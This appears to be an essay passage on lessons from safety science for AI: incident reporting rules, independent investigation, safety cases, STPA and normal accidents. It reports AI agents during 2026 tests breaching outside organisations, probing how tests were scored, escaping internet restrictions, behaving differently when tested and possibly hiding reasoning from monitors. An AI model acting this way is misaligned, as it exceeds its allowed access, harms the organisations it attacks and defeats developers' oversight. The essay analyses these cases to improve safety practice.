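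In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that the database and its research have helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build better and safer systems. He mentions the database's influence on international standards and on press coverage of fraud, but no product that a company changed. Companies may still have made such changes, since a product manager who reads an entry and adds a requirement has no reason to announce it.

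A company could test McGregor's idea without waiting for accidents. It could give relevant database entries to a random half of its product teams before they review a design, then compare how many of the failures found later each group had anticipated. If the teams given entries did no better, the company would have good reason to doubt that reading them helps.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but he acknowledges that after eight years they mostly haven't. If a company writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone, that account may be used against it in a lawsuit. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements that don't increase their liability. This might stop a company from repeating its own mistakes, but it would do little for its competitors, and McGregor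 founded the database so that companies could learn from one another.

### Who must report, and who can read the reports

Governments have begun to require reports of serious AI failures. The main rules differ in whom they cover and how quickly a company must act.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
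| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A state office for AI oversight | 72 hours |

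Only some of these duties apply so far. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then.

The AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the voluntary code sets out one way to comply. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

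Other developers will learn little from these reports. The European rules require companies to send them to regulators but do not require anyone to pass the details on to competitors. California exempts its reports from public records requests and will publish only an anonymous summary once a year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, as it does with pilots. But NASA publishes pilots' reports with the names removed, while California will combine companies' reports into a summary. Developers will not learn how to prevent a loss of control by reading how many occurred last year.

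The definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might therefore fall outside the law. The EU code seems to cover that case better, because it sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

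All these deadlines also depend on the developer knowing that something has happened. They can shorten the time between discovery and reporting, but they don't help when the developer hasn't noticed the accident.

### The 2026 breaches during AI tests

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems, normally in a closed environment with made-up targets. In 2026, several companies' models attacked real organisations instead. These cases are an unusually good test of incident sharing because similar failures happened at competing companies within a few months.

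Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's breaches dated back to April and happened in misconfigured evaluations. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes a similar case at Google. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports another at Meta, which blamed its testing partner, Irregular. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a later case at OpenAI, which arose during training rather than in a security test.

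| Company | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July |
| Google | May | September |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Meta | By August | August |
| OpenAI | 20 September | By 25 September |

Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July was the first public warning in this group. Google's breach, Anthropic's earliest breach and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face all happened before it. These companies had no public record to learn from, so their failures are better evidence that the warnings came too late than that people ignore shared warnings. If Anthropic had discovered and published its first breach in April, Google and OpenAI would have had a reason to check their own tests.

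However, a company may disclose a breach months late because it kept quiet or because it took that long to notice. Faster sharing would solve the first problem, but the second requires better monitoring. For example, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

OpenAI had earlier warnings of its own. The technical report it published in August lists two events before the attack. In May, agents used an internal software service in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the same service and caused an outage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face later that month got out through a separate weakness in this service, so repairing the earlier fault would not have prevented the attack. Stopping the tests until somebody understood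 why agents kept misusing the service might have. The events resemble those at Buncefield, where people dealt with each failure of the sticking gauge and carried on working. The pattern is probably clearer in hindsight than it was in May, when nobody knew which odd event would matter.

The 20 September case is a fairer test of Perrow's doubt because it came after the disclosures. An agent in a training run at OpenAI got past restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The hazard was the same as in July, an agent reaching systems that its developers had meant to keep it away from, though the fault was different. OpenAI had just investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a long report on it, so it can't have lacked information.

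This repeat fits Perrow's expectation that failures will continue after everyone knows about them, but it doesn't show why. OpenAI may have rushed to train its next model, or capable agents may simply be very hard to contain. OpenAI's response counts somewhat against the first explanation, because it stopped the run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, which must have been expensive. It also admitted the problem faster. In July the victim had to raise the alarm, while in September OpenAI itself stopped the run and published the case within five days.

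We cannot yet tell whether the disclosures made breaches rarer. By one count, there were five breaches before 16 July (three at Anthropic and one each at Google and OpenAI) and one in the twelve weeks since. Even at a constant rate, there would be about a 17% chance of at most one of the six falling in the later period, so the apparent steep fall could be due to chance. Some of the dates are uncertain, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they ran. Google took about four months to confirm its breach, so other companies may have had breaches in August or September that are not yet public.

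The AI Incident Database could mislead a researcher who tried to make this comparison. It dates one of Anthropic's breaches 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic announced it and presumably not the day it happened. Sorting by date would put this breach after Hugging Face's disclosure and make it look as though Anthropic had ignored a public warning. For OpenAI's attack, the editors inferred the date from Hugging Face's statement and explained how in a note to the database's *Incident 1604*. A separate field for the disclosure date would prevent this confusion.

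The entries can also reveal links between accidents at different companies that no single company would see. Irregular, the testing company that Meta blamed, had also worked with Anthropic on one of the evaluations that went wrong. This doesn't show that Irregular was at fault, because a company that runs tests for many developers will appear in more of their accidents, and Meta had an interest in blaming somebody else. But a supplier shared by several developers is a sensible place to look for a common cause, and a shared record helps investigators find that supplier.

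### Who should investigate?

Working out whether the tester or the developer was responsible takes more than a collection of articles. Carl Macrae, who criticised hospitals for copying aviation's reporting forms without its investigators, proposes in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021) that independent investigators examine AI failures as they do air crashes. ("Tin kickers" is a nickname for people who search aircraft wreckage.) The investigators would look at the whole system, including the companies and regulators, and make recommendations without assigning blame.

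In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board already investigates some accidents involving self-driving cars. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Richards and colleagues, Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk in that crash, partly because official investigators had published so much detail. Few entries in the AI Incident Database are backed by a comparably detailed investigation.

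Investigators can't make companies follow their recommendations, though. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Macrae writes that Tesla did not even acknowledge the NTSB's recommendations. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Florida, again killing the Tesla's driver. Following the recommendations might not have prevented this crash, but the industry had an official explanation of the first crash well before the second.

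The Hugging Face attack received a more limited outside investigation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers, although early accounts had described them as trying to cheat on the test.

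That difference affects the fix. A company that believed its agents wanted the answers might lock the answers away more securely. But if the agents were trying to understand the scoring, they might still attack other systems to learn how it worked, however well the company protected the answers.

METR had much less power than an air crash investigator. It has no legal power to demand records or question witnesses, so it could study the agents' messages only with OpenAI's cooperation. A developer can refuse such access after an embarrassing accident, or grant it for a few weeks and then end it. OpenAI also has no legal duty to respond to METR's findings. An agency with the NTSB's powers could at least demand the evidence. Barring its reports from use in lawsuits for damages, as the NTSB's are, would also weaken one of the main reasons McGregor gives for companies' silence.

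Such an agency would not have to investigate everything. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton describes, 27 are scams and impersonations, which are matters for the police, because a no-blame inquiry makes little sense when somebody intended the harm. Another 18 involve vehicles, robots and other physical systems, and 11 involve AI agents, cybersecurity and related misuse. Not all of these 29 are suitable for an inquiry, and the agency could investigate only the few each quarter that nobody yet understood.

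## What can the assurance of AI systems take from safety science?

Investigators can start work only after something has gone wrong. Assurance means giving people justified confidence beforehand that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For this, AI developers rely heavily on testing, in which they give a model thousands of questions or tasks and count how often it fails.

### How much can a clean test record show?

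The rule that gave a fuel depot an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on its failure rate after *n* clean fills also applies to a chatbot. After 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. If people use the chatbot a billion times a day, that limit still allows about 300,000 failures a day. The developer would need about three billion clean tests to show that it fails less than once in a billion uses.

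Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have spent decades working on software for critical systems such as aircraft. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they write that such systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and that testing alone can't show this. Engineers also need to understand how the system works, and nobody yet understands a large AI model in enough detail.

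The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and attackers can make that assumption false. Suppose an odd phrase makes a shop's chatbot reveal customers' addresses, and one message in 100,000 contains it. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen messages has a 90% chance of missing the phrase. Then somebody posts it online, and soon 1% of messages contain it. Nobody has changed the chatbot, but it now fails more than 30 times as often as the upper limit the rule gave.

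If the developer changes the system, the old tests are strictly evidence only about the old version. The developer may have good reason to think the new version behaves similarly, but that reason has to come from knowing what changed.

Tests can differ from real use in other ways too. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It may also reach some situations only after hours of work, so a short test would miss them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. After seeing these failures, OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests based on them.

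### Finding hazards before the first accident

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, trace accidents in modern aircraft to safety requirements that were wrong or missing. They claim that no modern aircraft has crashed because its builders failed to meet the requirements. Before the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. More tests against the same requirements would not have revealed that omission.

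Leveson's method for finding such gaps, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies her STAMP model before an accident happens. For example, an online shop might have an AI assistant that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can trigger refunds through the payment system.

The analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent, which here are the shop losing money and customers not getting money they are owed. They then look for hazards, which Leveson defines as states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the payment system will pay a refund on a customer's word alone. The shop can change how the payment system works, although it can't stop dishonest people from writing to it.

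Next, the analysts draw the control structure. A manager sets the refund policy, the assistant instructs the payment system, and the warehouse reports which parcels have come back. They take each instruction in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology lists four kinds of control error, which for the refund instruction might be:

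| Kind of error | What the assistant does | Constraint that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Refunds an order that the customer never sent back | The payment system requires a warehouse scan of the parcel |
| Missing action | Refuses a refund that the customer is owed | A customer can always ask a person to review a refusal |
| Wrong timing | Sends a second refund before the first one is confirmed | The payment system accepts one refund per item |
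| Action that goes on too long | Keeps paying after staff have discovered a fraud | Staff can switch off refunds at once |

Finally, the analysts ask why each error might happen. The assistant might send a second refund because the payment system was slow to confirm the first, so the assistant's process model still showed the first as unpaid. Both systems could be working as designed. Someone who tested only the assistant would probably miss this problem.

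The constraints can create new hazards. If the warehouse scanner breaks down, honest customers will have to wait for their money. The analysts therefore have to repeat the process with the safeguards included.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to an AI system that monitors drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice. In both cases they found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and organisations used the system. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for controlling an untrustworthy AI agent, and reported that the method can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. These results are useful, but neither study shows that applying STPA to a system reduces the harm it causes.

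### Leveson's lessons for AI

Dobbe also applies seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. For the shop, they might mean the following.

| Lesson | At the shop |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | An assistant that always follows an unfair policy will treat customers unfairly every time |
| Accidents involve the whole system, including its organisations | Investigators ask who set the assistant's targets as well as which message fooled it |
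| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Managers write down what must never happen, and don't rely on an average error rate |
| Operators make errors because of the conditions they work in | A clerk who has to approve 500 refunds an hour will miss some bad ones |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Removing every bug won't supply a requirement that nobody wrote |
| Systems tend to drift towards higher risk | Someone keeps track of how often managers raise the refund limit |
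| Blame gets in the way of safety | The shop finds out why the clerk approved a bad refund before disciplining anyone |

In Dobbe's main example, Dutch authorities using an automated risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe's point is that the system's designers had not considered what a false accusation would do to a family. A more accurate system might have accused fewer families, but if the designers had considered the harm, they could also have required officials to hear the family's side before demanding any money.

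The lesson about probability is the most debatable. A ban on accusing innocent families is a good constraint, but no fraud office can meet it perfectly, so somebody still has to estimate how often the office will accuse innocent families and decide whether that is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby use numerical failure rates for this and separately judge how much to trust those rates.

### How to build a safety case

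A safety case sets out the reasons for trusting a system so that others can check them for flaws. For example, the shop might use one to show that wrongful refunds won't ruin it.

- **Claim:** Wrongful refunds cost the shop no more than $5,000 a day.
- **Argument:** The payment system refuses any refund that would take the day's total above $5,000, whatever the assistant asks for. Wrongful refunds can't exceed total refunds.
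- **Evidence:** An engineer has reviewed the code behind the limit, tested it with larger amounts, and checked who can change it.
- **Doubts:** The assistant might also be able to issue vouchers. A manager might raise the limit before Christmas and forget to lower it.

Bloomfield and Rushby call these doubts defeaters. They want whoever writes the case to answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The shop could answer the doubt about vouchers by removing the assistant's access to them.

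The argument works because it doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves. The payment limit is what Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, a simpler component that checks or restricts one that engineers can't fully understand. They complain that AI companies mostly try to reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, and compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse.

Guards are harder to build when the danger is in the meaning of a text. A guard in a payment system can compare two numbers, but a guard against dangerous medical advice has to interpret the advice, so it will probably need AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of guards, with simpler ones checking the more complicated ones. But two AI models trained on similar data can still fail together, as *Challenger*'s two seals did.

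The shop also wants to claim that the assistant treats honest customers fairly. The payment limit doesn't support this claim and may delay those customers' refunds, so the shop needs evidence about the assistant itself. Bloomfield and Rushby advise asking how much each piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a team tries to provoke the assistant into unfair refusals and fails. A fair assistant would pass this test 95% of the time, but the team is so inexperienced that an unfair one would pass 60% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that the assistant was fair should now be only 61% confident. If an unfair assistant would pass just 10% of the time, the same result would justify about 90% confidence.

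### What AI developers borrowed

The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for companies to explain why they think their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name and general idea of the safety case without much of the practice behind it. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases are about whether to release a finished model, and their main argument is that testers found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, not merely because they pass tests such as having birds fired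 into them. In one published outline of an AI safety case, the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence was enough.

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative whose top claim is that an advanced AI system does not have a catastrophic impact. They divide this claim into two dangers: a model that appears to share its developers' aims but does not, and a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they ask what the developers did during development, at release and afterwards. This is an illustration built from published research, so it can show developers what to include but not whether any actual model is safe.

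### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, eight days after one of its agents got past restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI set out plans for safety cases that apply before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

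*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the checks. The documents must cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

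These rules address some familiar ways in which organisations fail to act on lessons. The dissenting report is an organised search for defeaters. The automatic pause stops the work if a warning is ignored, whereas the pipeline at Buncefield went on delivering petrol after the gauge had stuck. But everyone with a veto works for a company that loses money when training stops, and the dissenting employee may hope for promotion from the people whose case he is criticising.

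The rules also covered only reinforcement learning at first, not use of the model by employees or the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model is used internally or released to the public. It adds that OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. If the company does this reliably, it may do more good than the documents, because it removes one of the hazards.

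By December, OpenAI had also proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. It wants to base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

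### Who checks the case?

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the assessments also support its commitments under a White House accord that AI companies signed in September.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
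|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it can interview |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
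| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, the lack of observed attempts is much weaker evidence that it made none.

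OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms protect Apollo's reporting, but in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than that promise, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see it as a retreat.

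Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A safety case that describes a monitor somebody has switched off would be as wrong as the Turkish DC-10's maintenance record, and an assessor who studies only the model will not find the error.

Assessors also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

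### Objections to borrowing these methods

The most basic objection is that little evidence supports safety cases, even in the industries that have used them for decades, according to the 2020 manifesto on safety research. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in one standard notation, according to Feakins and colleagues, but this shows only that the notation is popular. In one of the best-known failures, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe.

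Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a related worry about AI. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence, because writing a safety case may distort their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks from the start of development. Both could be right, since the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case were also supposed to gather evidence this way.

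Researchers could test this without waiting for accidents. They could write several safety cases for AI systems, plant serious errors in some, and count how many of the errors reviewers find with and without a dissenting report. If reviewers missed most of them, regulators would have good reason not to rely on safety cases alone.

Another objection is that a safety case needs a stated use, but people use the same AI model to write poems, diagnose rashes and run software. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the US aviation regulator certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft. They suggest that AI developers study a range of representative uses in detail, including everyday ones. A company that builds a product on the model, such as the shop, can then write a safety case for its own use.

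A training run is easier to describe than a public release because the developer chooses the computers, tasks and network connections, and so can state fairly precisely where the model is supposed to operate. The claim that a model can't reach the internet during training therefore suits a safety case better than the claim that a chatbot is safe for everyone. The first claim can still be false, as the escapes of 2026 showed.

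Borrowing methods from safety science may also give people unwarranted confidence in AI systems, if they associate safety cases with the low accident rates of airliners. Those rates depend on decades of flight records, detailed requirements and engineers who understand the parts. An honest developer can state how confident it is, but even 95% confidence may not be enough. If a company approves 20 training runs, each with an independent 95% chance that its safety case is right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%.

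### Will AI have normal accidents?

Several researchers have applied Perrow's normal accident theory to AI. Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems are often part of opaque and tightly coupled networks, so their failures can spread before anyone contains them. In 2021 Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy combined Perrow's theory with high reliability theory to judge which AI uses need the most attention. Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy argued in 2023 that AI systems will become more tightly coupled as they interact directly with one another, and that a normal accident will eventually happen.

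The argument about complexity is convincing. Even a model's developers can't fully explain its behaviour, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Coupling varies much more from one use to another. A student who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can check it tomorrow. There is much less room to correct a mistake when an assistant pays out money, or when a company sends one update to millions of customers. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, which involved no AI, crashed millions of computers around the world.

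The claim that normal accidents are inevitable is as hard to test for AI as it was for nuclear plants. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents interacted in ways nobody had planned, which might make it look like a normal accident, but Perrow's strict definition could exclude it because OpenAI had already had two warnings about the same internal service.

Perrow's practical advice is useful even if the accidents aren't inevitable. Suppose fraudsters trick the refund assistant into paying them $50 ten times a minute, and staff notice after two hours. The shop loses $60,000. If the payment system holds every refund for an hour, staff can cancel the last hour's refunds, and the loss falls to $30,000. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop the payments after ten minutes. Both measures help even if the shop doesn't know how the fraud works, though honest customers will wait longer for their money.

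The ability to stop a system is valuable for the same reason, but only if the stop button works, and the one at Buncefield did not. Safeguards can also add the complexity that Perrow warned about. Bloomfield and Rushby want recovery mechanisms to loosen coupling and simplify interactions. By that standard, a simple payment limit is better than a second AI model that negotiates with the first.

### What counts as AI safety?

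AI researchers disagree about what safety means at least as much as safety scientists do. In Bloomfield and Rushby's field, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. AI researchers use "safety" for both and for much more. A shop's AI assistant has a security problem if a customer can trick it into paying him, and a safety problem if it misreads an honest message. The distinction matters because attackers look for weaknesses and repeat whatever works, so the failure rate on ordinary messages is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed.

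People also disagree about how much harm something must be able to cause before it counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues cite an influential framework for AI safety cases that covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm. An engineer would normally call it a hazard earlier, while it is still easy to fix.

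Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 that AI safety should include all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They consider it a mistake to define the field by catastrophic risks or as a branch of safety engineering. Their definition would put researchers on bias and privacy in the same field as those who worry about losing control of AI, but a company could not use it to decide which harms to work on first. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to consider everyday harms, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

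AI developers could agree on what to count without settling the definition. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. The body could start with a common rule for counting the times an agent acts outside the limits its developer set, even when nobody gets hurt.
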